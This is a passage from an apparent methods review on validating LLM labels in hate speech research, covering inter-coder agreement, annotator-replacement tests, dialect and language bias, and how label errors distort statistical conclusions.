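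In December 2025, Piot and colleagues reported poor results for three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral Nemo, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models labelled about 39,000 posts from HateXplain, MHS and DETESTS, each with labels from three people. The table gives the kappas.

| | DETESTS | HateXplain | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human coder and the other two | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
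| Mistral Nemo and the human majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 and the human majority | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) and the human majority | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The paper's error counts for HateXplain do not match the near-zero kappas in the two lowest rows. For Llama 3.1, the paper lists 2,794 misses and 691 false alarms among 20,109 posts, of which 29.5% are hateful. Those counts would give a kappa of 0.54, and DeepSeek's would give 0.55. Either the counts cover only some of the posts or one set of figures is wrong, so the near-zero kappas need to be confirmed before anyone relies on them.

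Piot and colleagues suspected that kappa is too harsh where people legitimately disagree, so they also used cross-rater reliability, a measure that other researchers proposed in 2021. It treats the people and the models as two groups that each carried out the same labelling exercise. Cross-kappa, κₓ, is the chance-corrected agreement between a label from one group and a label from the other on the same post. Dividing it by the agreement within the groups gives the normalised version:

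normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ within people × κ within models)

A value near 1 means that the human and model groups differ only by the noise within each. The models scored between 0.36 and 0.41, which Piot and colleagues read as a partial match with human judgement. Much of that score comes from normalising, which divides the raw agreement between the groups by a measure of the agreement within them. The less the models agree with one another, the more this raises the score. On HateXplain, agreement was 0.51 among the people and 0.24 among the models, so normalising nearly triples the raw value.

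That correction makes sense when the members of a group are interchangeable and differ by chance, but these models were not interchangeable. On HateXplain, Llama and DeepSeek had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had a kappa below 0.1 with Nemo. A researcher who uses one model's labels gets that model's errors, even if the group scores well.

On HateXplain, the models' average pairwise kappa was 0.24 but their alpha was −0.03. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of flagging, while alpha pools all the coders' labels. A gap like this means that some coders flagged far more than others, as Nemo did.

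Piot and colleagues then tested whether model labels can at least show which of several hate speech classifiers is best. They simulated classifiers by flipping a growing share of the human majority labels, and scored each one against both the human labels and the model's labels. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Nemo's labels gave a τ of about 0.95 or higher on every dataset. Llama's gave 0.79 to 0.93, despite kappas of 0.05 or less. DeepSeek's gave −0.75 on MHS, where its kappa was slightly negative.

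This pattern suggests that the ranking test is very easy to pass. The simulated classifiers differ only in how many random errors they make, so any labels with even a weak positive correlation with the human labels will tend to rank them correctly. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and a model that shares one classifier's errors will rank it too high. The result therefore gives limited support for using LLM labels to choose between real classifiers and no support for using them to measure prevalence.

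Nakamura, Tan and Yean reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 13 models the same codebooks they had used themselves. On seven of the 14 tasks, the human coders had an alpha above 0.4 with one another, averaging 0.61. On these tasks, every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an average alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders. On the other seven, the human coders averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

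The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside and split the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third coder on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the people. If a share p of the models labels a text yes, 2p(1 − p) measures how divided they are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. On the same tasks, this measure averaged 0.08 where all three people agreed and 0.25 where they didn't.

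If unclear rules cause much of this disagreement, better rules should reduce it. The researchers rewrote the codebook for one task, on whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, to add clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. The new codebook more than doubled agreement between the human coders, and several recent models using it reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with those coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, so a codebook that helps people can be too long for a weak model.

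They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. The crowd workers agreed with the three coders consistently less than the models did. This fits with what Gilardi and colleagues found and suggests that outperforming crowd workers is an easy standard to meet.

The human coding in this comparison was weaker than in a well-run project. The three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The researchers also drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may suit models. However, the main findings held when they used the original, more detailed codebooks from three further papers.

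The 14 tasks cover topics such as taxes, gun control and moral rhetoric, but not hate speech. Alpha among human coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, so an average across the tasks is a poor guide to any one of them.

### What could explain the difference

Model size alone cannot explain why Piot and colleagues found less agreement between models and people than Nakamura and colleagues did. The first study used small models and the second included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but both tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That model had almost no agreement with people in the first study and agreement of at least 0.47 on the more reliable tasks in the second.

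Compression is also unlikely to be the main cause. Piot and colleagues ran their models in 4-bit form, but the evidence in the section on choosing a model gives no reason to expect 4-bit compression to remove nearly all agreement.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Piot and colleagues asked the models whether a message contained hate speech, without giving a definition or examples. The human labels followed narrower rules. In HateXplain, for instance, the researchers counted every post labelled "offensive" as non-hate, a rule the prompt did not include. Nakamura and colleagues' prompts included a definition of the category and rules for classifying texts.

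The answer format probably mattered too. Piot and colleagues' software restricted each answer to a single token, either "True" or "False". DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it to reason before answering, so it would rarely have started with either word on its own. The restriction could also have hidden refusals by any of the models. Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, asked their models to reason step by step.

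The task itself may be harder, since hate speech depends on context and social knowledge. However, the human coders in Piot and colleagues' datasets agreed with one another fairly well, so their labels contained a pattern that the models failed to reproduce. Neither team tested these explanations one at a time. Running Llama 3.1 on the same posts, first with a definition, then letting it reason before answering, then without compression, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

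### Stronger models on hate speech

Results from 2026 suggest that better models and prompts narrow the gap. On HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a definition in the prompt and measured precision and recall that imply a kappa of about 0.55 with the human label. GPT-5.6 Luna's figures imply 0.40. Pairs of human coders reach 0.51 on this dataset, so Sol agrees with the human label about as well as two coders agree with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the human label is a majority label, which is less noisy than one person's.

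Results on MHS were less encouraging. Omar and colleagues tested 11 language models on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, with the task's definition and guidelines in the prompt. The labels had three levels of severity, and alpha among the human coders was 0.53. No model passed the researchers' test for replacing a human coder (explained below). The dataset's labels come from thousands of people who each judged a few posts, so they may reflect opinions that no short definition captures.

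On ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots, human coders reached an alpha of 0.72. Replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's gave an alpha of 0.73, while using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's label reduced it to 0.58. Even the lower figure implies an agreement of roughly 0.5 between Llama and a person, far above the near-zero values in Piot and colleagues' study. Strong models can therefore match human coders on some datasets of hateful or abusive language but not on others.

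### The alternative annotator test

A kappa or F1 score has no natural pass mark, because even a human coder would not score 1 against the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, instead proposes comparing how well the model matches a group of coders with how well one of the coders matches the rest.

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of posts.
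2. The researcher sets one coder aside. For each post, the researcher works out what share of the remaining coders gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the coder set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the model did at least as well as that coder (a share ρ_f of posts) and how often the coder did at least as well as the model (ρ_h). Ties count for both.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. With d̄ = ρ_h − ρ_f, s the standard deviation of the differences and n posts, t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).
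5. The researcher repeats this for every coder and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders, which means two out of three.

Suppose that on 100 posts the model agrees with the other coders better than a given coder does on 8, worse on 12, and equally well on 80. Then ρ_f is 0.88, ρ_h is 0.92 and s is about 0.45. With the margin of 0.15 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for skilled coders, t is −2.5 and the model wins, even though it did slightly worse than the coder. With the margin of 0.10 they recommend for crowd workers, t is −1.3 and the model does not win.

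Many results depend on the margin, ε. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts because experts cost more, but this margin also allows a model to replace experts while falling further short of them. A researcher who will draw scientific conclusions from the labels has good reason to choose a smaller margin, and should choose it before seeing the results. Readers also need to know how closely the human coders agreed with each other, since a model can pass easily when compared with careless coders.

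Rare categories cause a more serious problem, which the researchers describe in an appendix. If 10% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything does as well as a careful coder on about 90% of posts and worse on the other 10%. That 10% shortfall is within a margin of 0.15, so the program would pass with enough posts. The researchers fix this by weighting each post by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that hateful and harmless posts count equally overall. The program then does worse than the coder on half of the total weight and fails.

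Weighting makes the sample less informative, though. The effective number of posts becomes

n_eff = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²)

For 100 posts of which 10 are hateful, this gives 36. When hate is very rare, the result is about four times the number of hateful posts, no matter how many harmless posts the coders read, so a random sample of 50 to 100 ordinary posts is far too small.

Omar and colleagues' newer version, the AltRA-Test, compares alphas instead of counting wins. A program repeatedly resamples the posts, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's. It then compares the alpha of the mixed labels with the alpha of the all-human labels. By default, replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%, so on MHS, alpha could fall from 0.53 to about 0.48. The model passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within the limit.

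Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that always gives the most common label is unlikely to pass the test unless the human coders barely agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model giving random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The test also needs larger samples for yes-or-no labels. With 200 items, it accepted 82% of simulated models that were truly better than the human coders when there were two labels, and at least 98% when there were four or more.

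Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when each model used the prompt that worked best for it. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the prompts after seeing the results on the same items.

### Are human labels the right standard?

All these measures treat human labels as the standard, and some researchers now doubt that they should. When a model and a coder disagree, the model may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both answers. Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers usually count every disagreement as the model's error, which ignores the last two possibilities. They report that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, and that a clearer codebook reduces both kinds of disagreement. They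 see little reason to prefer careful human coders to capable models on quality alone, and propose "ambiguity-aware bounds" for texts that have no single right answer.

Two other political scientists, James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling (2026), raise the same doubt in a working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. Nakamura and colleagues cite it as part of a growing literature that questions whether human labels are free of error, and for its method of checking how far a study's conclusion depends on labelling errors that are not random. This check is useful whichever side is right, because it does not require deciding whose labels are true.

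The argument has an important weakness for hate speech research, because a model and a human coder can agree equally often with the reference labels but make different errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A second coder misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, while a model catches all 100 and wrongly flags 40. Both agree with the reference labels on 96% of posts, and the model has the higher kappa (0.81 against 0.78). But the coder's errors cancel out, so the coder's labels give the correct prevalence of 10%, while the model's give 14%. Nakamura and colleagues compared agreement, so their main results do not show whether the models labelled too many posts as hateful or too few.

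Checking for disagreement between models also misses some errors, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake on the same post. Hua and colleagues' results for off-topic replies show the value of an independent human check, since two people who agreed almost perfectly revealed a consistent error in the model. But as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, no test based on human labels can detect errors that the model shares with the coders.

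Much of the dispute depends on whether the coding is descriptive or prescriptive. In descriptive coding, people's judgments are the standard by definition, so a model that is "more consistent" than they are is measuring something else. For descriptive coding, Omar and colleagues provide a stricter version of their test, which a model also fails if it makes the labels agree too much.

The result also depends on who the coders are. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all 123 coders. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx coders, but with 13 separate tests, some narrow failures are likely to occur by chance.

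Calderon and colleagues also point out that, with hate speech, a single coder from an underrepresented group often notices an offence that the others miss. They suggest giving more weight to such coders, or to posts that only one coder flagged. These weights can decide whether a model passes, so researchers should fix them in advance and explain them.

In prescriptive coding, the codebook is the standard, and the human labels are fallible evidence of how it applies to each post. A researcher can check those labels by asking someone who knows the codebook well to review posts on which the model and the coders disagree, without revealing which label came from the model. If that person often sides with the model, the reference labels need correcting, and the paper should report the scores before and after. The check should also include some posts on which the model and the coders agreed, because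 correcting only the disagreements leaves shared mistakes in place and can raise the model's score but never lower it.

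## Checking whether errors fall unevenly on groups, dialects and languages

A model can agree well with human coders overall and still ruin a comparison between groups. Suppose 10% of posts are hateful in each of two communities, A and B. The model catches 80% of the hateful posts in both, but it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in A and only 5% in B. It then reports these prevalences:

A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%

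B: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Community A appears to have a third more hate than community B, though the true figures are identical. On a validation sample with equal numbers of posts from both, raw agreement would be 0.91 and kappa 0.60, and neither figure would reveal the problem. Labelling more posts makes the problem worse, because it narrows the margin of error around a difference that doesn't exist.

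In general, if both communities have the same true prevalence p, the false difference between them is

p(r_A − r_B) + (1 − p)(f_A − f_B)

where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When hate is rare, nearly all the weight falls on the false-positive rates. At 1% prevalence, the same model would report 10.7% for A and 5.8% for B, so A would look almost twice as hateful. Halving the recall in one community would move its figure by only 0.4 points.

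### African American English

The best-documented gap concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Long before LLMs, classifiers trained on human labels flagged it too often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research in which such classifiers were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they were written in this dialect.

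LLM labels can pass on dialect bias to classifiers trained on them. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets. They trained classifiers on each model's labels and tested them on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The classifiers put more of the African American English tweets into categories such as hateful, offensive or abusive. That alone could reflect a real difference between the tweets, but the classifiers also had a higher false-positive rate on the African American English tweets. Because the study tested classifiers trained on LLM labels, some of the bias could have arisen or grown during training.

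In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in both dialects with the same content. He tested 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 18 of them labelled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points.

That figure shouldn't be applied to hate labels on ordinary posts, because the messages were few and all heated, and the question was about toxicity. The models also read ten messages at a time with the dialects mixed, so neighbouring texts may have influenced the answers. But the direction of the bias was almost the same across models from nine organisations, so changing model is unlikely to remove it.

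In a second experiment, names had much weaker effects than dialect. Of the 19 models, 18 rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive than people with typically White names, but by only 1.2 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in just one model.

### What counting changed labels can show

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and marked the speaker as African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean in two ways. In one version, they put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before the sentence. In the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in that identity's dialect. The table gives the share of labels that changed, with the range across the five identities. The figures here are from their 2024 preprint.

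| | Identity named | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo was 99% accurate on the original sentences but changed about one label in ten when those sentences were rewritten. High accuracy on standard English is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle other varieties.

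It is unclear how much of this is bias. With GPT-4 Turbo, the British rewrites changed more labels (10.5%) than the African American ones (8.5%), so much of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. The prompt for the rewrites specified stereotyped speech and mannerisms, and some rewrites changed the meaning. In one example, a wish to shoot children became a call for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the label changed to "not hateful". Llama also refused in 372 of 15,000 cases. If those refusals stayed in the data as rewrites, they could account for up to 2.5 percentage points of the changes.

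A count of changed labels also doesn't show whether they changed to "hateful" or to "not hateful", which matters when comparing groups. The preprint's introduction reports more changes among harmless sentences, but its results section describes hateful sentences becoming "not hateful" in most models. It does report that harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the other dialects, a pattern that would inflate those groups' figures.

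### German scored against English

Bias can also affect whole languages, including well-resourced ones. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) examined the Perspective API, a scoring service and not an LLM classifier. In a sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere.

To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German originals scored higher by a median of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Italian tweets and their English translations scored almost the same. A moderator using a cutoff of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation, and about four times more at a typical cutoff.

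Machine translation might have softened the insults, so the team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The results were similar. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, and rude users are unlikely to explain that difference. A few exact scores recurred often in German, which suggests a fault in the model.

Nogara and colleagues collected these scores in 2022 and 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed, but studies from that period are still affected. One such study, which they cite, used Perspective to compare Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. The bias alone might have produced this result.

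### Languages with little training data

Researchers often lack labelled posts to test on in languages that are rarer online. Functional tests can help. These are short sentences with a clear correct label, each written to test one ability. HateCheck, the original English set from 2021, includes pairs of sentences that use the same slur or swear word in different ways. In one pair, "queer" is an insult in one sentence and part of a remark about fighting for queer rights in the other. A system that reacts only to the word must get one of them wrong. Four systems tested in 2021 labelled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs.

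Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual moderation models, on such contrasting cases in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful cases above harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. The systems scored below the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between their best and worst languages was wider.

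General-purpose LLMs show a milder version of the same pattern. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's o3 reached an F1 of 0.89 in Indonesian, 0.88 in Vietnamese, 0.83 in Tagalog and 0.80 in Thai. Thai was also the weakest language for Gemini, but Qwen was weakest in Tagalog, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.77 in Vietnamese. Researchers therefore can't assume that languages will rank in the same order for a different model. Most models did worst on counterspeech.

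Performance on real comments can be much lower. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 LLMs sort 5,000 Bangla comments into six categories. F1 fell below 0.45 on some topics, and larger models weren't reliably better. Sorting into six categories is harder than making a yes-or-no choice. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

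### Are people any less biased?

Human coders also over-flag some dialects. Non-Black coders are more likely than Black coders to rate African American English as toxic (as discussed in the section on human coding). In another study that Sabadin and colleagues review, coders who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. If researchers evaluate a model against such labels, it can score well by repeating the coders' bias.

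Few studies have LLMs and people judge the same texts, so we don't yet know whether an LLM is fairer than the people it replaces. Törnberg tested no human coders, and Sabadin and colleagues compared systems with people across languages but not dialects. *NLPositionality* (2023) had 484 people judge 300 posts that GPT-4, Perspective and other systems also judged, and found that the systems' agreement with people varied with the people's education and ethnicity. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that LLMs given personas were biased in significantly different ways from human coders. Replacing people with such a model may therefore exchange one bias for another, and results from the two kinds of labels won't be comparable.

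People and models also seem to respond in opposite ways when told a text's dialect. Human coders who knew that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. When Okpala and Cheng put the dialect in the prompt, the model placed more of those tweets in the negative categories. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found a similar effect outside hate speech, where calling someone a dialect speaker brought out more bias than showing the model text in dialect. Identical instructions for coders and models are usually best, but a note about dialect is an exception, and researchers should test its effect before using it.

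### Running the check

Researchers should above all check the subgroups that their study compares. A study of whether hate rose after an event should compare the model's error rates before and after it, and a study of several countries should compare them across languages. Researchers should also check errors separately by who wrote the posts and by whom the posts are about, since a model can label posts by Muslim authors fairly and still miss attacks on Muslims. The comparison of seven moderation systems showed that models can diverge sharply by target group.

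It's best to choose a short list of comparisons before seeing any results. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a gap by luck, even if no real gaps exist. The difference between the best and worst group is especially misleading. Suppose coders check 100 harmless posts in each of eleven languages, and the model's true false-positive rate is 10% in all of them. The highest and lowest measured rates will still typically be 9 or 10 percentage points apart.

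Researchers should compare both the false-positive rate and recall across groups, reporting each separately. Precision isn't enough, because it also depends on the prevalence of hateful content in each group. The false-positive rate can mislead on its own, since a model that can't process a language and so flags nothing in it has a false-positive rate of zero there. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated on this measure.

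Researchers also need to count refusals for each group. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful texts politely. The models refused more often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. If the same happens with labelling, texts that attack some groups will be missing more labels than others.

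The number of coded posts per group depends on the size of the gap that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates a and b at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

| Difference to detect | Posts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 10% or 5% | 430 harmless posts |
| False-positive rate of 2% or 1% | 2,300 harmless posts |
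| Recall of 0.80 or 0.60 | 80 hateful posts |
| Recall of 0.80 or 0.70 | 290 hateful posts |

These figures assume random samples within each group. Stratified samples with unequal weights need more.

Törnberg warns that the usual comparison with a small human-coded sample is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. For example, if 50 of 500 validation posts come from community A and about 45 of those are harmless, the model would wrongly flag four or five at a 10% false-positive rate and two or three at 5%. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

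Matched texts are a cheaper way to look for dialect bias. Speakers of the dialect rewrite, say, 200 harmless posts from the sample, keeping the meaning, and the model labels both versions. If b labels change from harmless to hateful and c change the other way, the net shift is (b − c)/n, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If 24 labels change in one direction (b) and 6 in the other (c), the net shift is 9 points and z is 3.3, well beyond what chance would explain. If 15 change in each direction, the total is still 30 but there is no net shift. A second set of rewrites, in informal standard English, shows how much rewording alone changes the labels. Matched texts isolate the effect of dialect but can't be used to estimate error rates on real posts, so they supplement the coded samples.

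Functional tests can show whether a model misses threats against one target group more often than against another. Ng and colleagues built theirs from 655 templates per language, each with a gap that researchers can fill with the names of different groups, and native speakers checked the results. Researchers should read the scores test by test, because a model with a good average can still fail completely on counterspeech.

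Researchers learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect HateCheck score, reported earlier, leaves little room to detect differences, and the test sentences may have been in models' training data. The Southeast Asian tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese also omit reclaimed slurs and deliberate mixing of languages. A few dozen new templates on the study's own topic, checked by native speakers, are a better test than a well-known set.

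### When a gap appears

Before researchers change anything, people who know the dialect or language should review the errors blind, as the previous section described. If the model is wrong, the errors often have a common cause, such as friendly use of a slur, which a general rule in the codebook can address. Researchers should then test the new wording on fresh posts from every group, because a rule that reduces errors for one group can increase them for another.

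Raising the cutoff for one group lowers its false-positive rate, but the model then misses more hate in that group's posts. A different model may have a smaller gap between groups, so researchers should consider that gap as well as average accuracy when choosing a model.

For a poorly served language, training a small model on that language's own labelled posts may work better than prompting. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, did this for 14 languages, and the trained models beat GPT-4o prompted without examples in every one. Training one model on all the languages raised macro-F1 by 5 points in Spanish but lowered it by 16 in Persian and Malay and by 13 in Bengali. Combining only languages that had helped one another in earlier tests, such as Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, raised macro-F1 in Persian by 3 points.

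Training can also reduce bias directly. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier to detect toxic text while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on text in that dialect, with little loss of accuracy. The method requires access to the model's training, so it can't be used on an LLM available only through an API.

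If a gap remains, researchers can have people code the texts being compared, or use a human-coded sample from each group to correct the estimates, as the next section explains. They can also limit the claim to changes within one group. If the error rates stay constant over time, the measured change is the true change multiplied by r − f. In community A, a rise from 10% to 12% would be measured as a rise from 17% to 18.4%, which is in the right direction but too small. This no longer holds if the community's language changes, for example because many new members write in another dialect.

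## Drawing statistical conclusions from imperfect labels

Most studies of hate speech use labels to compute an estimate, such as a prevalence, a difference between groups or a regression coefficient. The usual formula for the estimate's margin of error treats every label as correct, so a study of ten million posts can report a wrong figure with a tiny margin of error.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong scientific conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, by accident or on purpose. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. In LLM hacking, the analysis can be standard, because the problem is in the labels it uses.

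### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, on topics including party manifestos, jokes and hate speech. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

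The researchers then generated 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another. Nearly half of the groupings came from facts recorded in the datasets, such as the author's party or gender. For the rest, the researchers split the texts by keyword, by length or at random. They tested each hypothesis with a logistic regression,

log[P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] = α + βx

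where y is the label and x shows which group a text belongs to. They ran it once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, about 1.4 million regressions in all. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels turned a non-significant difference into a significant one (a false positive), made a significant difference disappear (a missed effect) or reversed its direction.

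| | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and hypotheses where they don't, so the paper's headline figure of 31% is an average of error rates, not a simple count of hypotheses. The paper's list of recommendations puts the risk at 27% for large models and 47% for small ones, but the detailed results support 31% and 50%.

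The smallest models were hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed far fewer effects but produced false positives about as often. Random labels seldom create a difference between groups, because they are equally wrong in both. A false positive rate of 26% suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups, as in the earlier example of two communities with equal amounts of hate.

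The models' labels also produced inaccurate effect sizes. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the figure from human labels.

The researchers calculated all these error rates as if the human labels were correct. To make that more plausible, they removed texts on which coders had disagreed, but real collections contain such texts, and models probably do worse on them. Some of the errors are also trivial, since a p-value of 0.049 with one set of labels and 0.051 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion. The researchers therefore tested whether the regression coefficients from the two sets of labels differed significantly. They differed in 58% to 66% of the cases with wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so over a third of these errors may be borderline.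 But the coefficients also differed significantly in 21% to 28% of the cases where the conclusions matched.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's best models would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much. Increasing Llama's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered its overall risk by only 5 points, and the false positive rates give little reason to expect that stronger models will solve that problem.

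### The results for hate speech

Three of the tasks use tweets linked to prominent American hate groups from 2015 to 2017. The table gives the overall risk of a wrong conclusion.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Range across 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate, implicit hate or neither | 26% | 33% | 26–56% |
| Six types of implicit hate | 34% | 36% | 34–57% |
| Which of 26 groups a tweet attacks | 39% | 38% | 36–55% |

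Even on the simplest task, the best model had a risk of about one in four. Configurations with a higher F1 tended to have a lower risk, but the correlations were weak (−0.18, −0.15 and −0.07 for the three tasks). A good F1 on a validation sample is therefore weak evidence that a comparison based on the labels will be correct.

These figures don't transfer directly to a study comparing, say, hate before and after a policy change. For the first two tasks, every hypothesis came from splitting the tweets by keyword, by length or at random. Keyword splits may be unusually hard for a model. If it tends to label tweets containing a certain word as hateful regardless of context, the comparison will show a difference that the model created. Random splits are much easier. The tweets also contain far more hate than ordinary traffic.

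### Getting the wanted answer on purpose

A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues tested many combinations of the two. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination made it disappear in 98.1% of cases, and some combination reversed it in 68%.

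The 94.4% is less surprising given that each task had around 90 combinations or more. Even with perfect labels, 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. More worryingly, a researcher choosing only among the seven best models could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses. Reviewers would accept any of these models without question, and the paper would mention only one of them, with one reasonable prompt.

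### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with wrong conclusions, using a regression that explained 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from F1.

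The prompt's share of under 1%, mentioned earlier, understates its importance because a better prompt also raises F1, which the regression counts separately. The best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average.

The most useful warning sign is a p-value near the 0.05 significance threshold, because researchers can see it in their own results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time. Errors were also most common when the p-value from the model's labels was near 0.05, but they remained common further away, so a very small p-value doesn't prove that the labels are sound.

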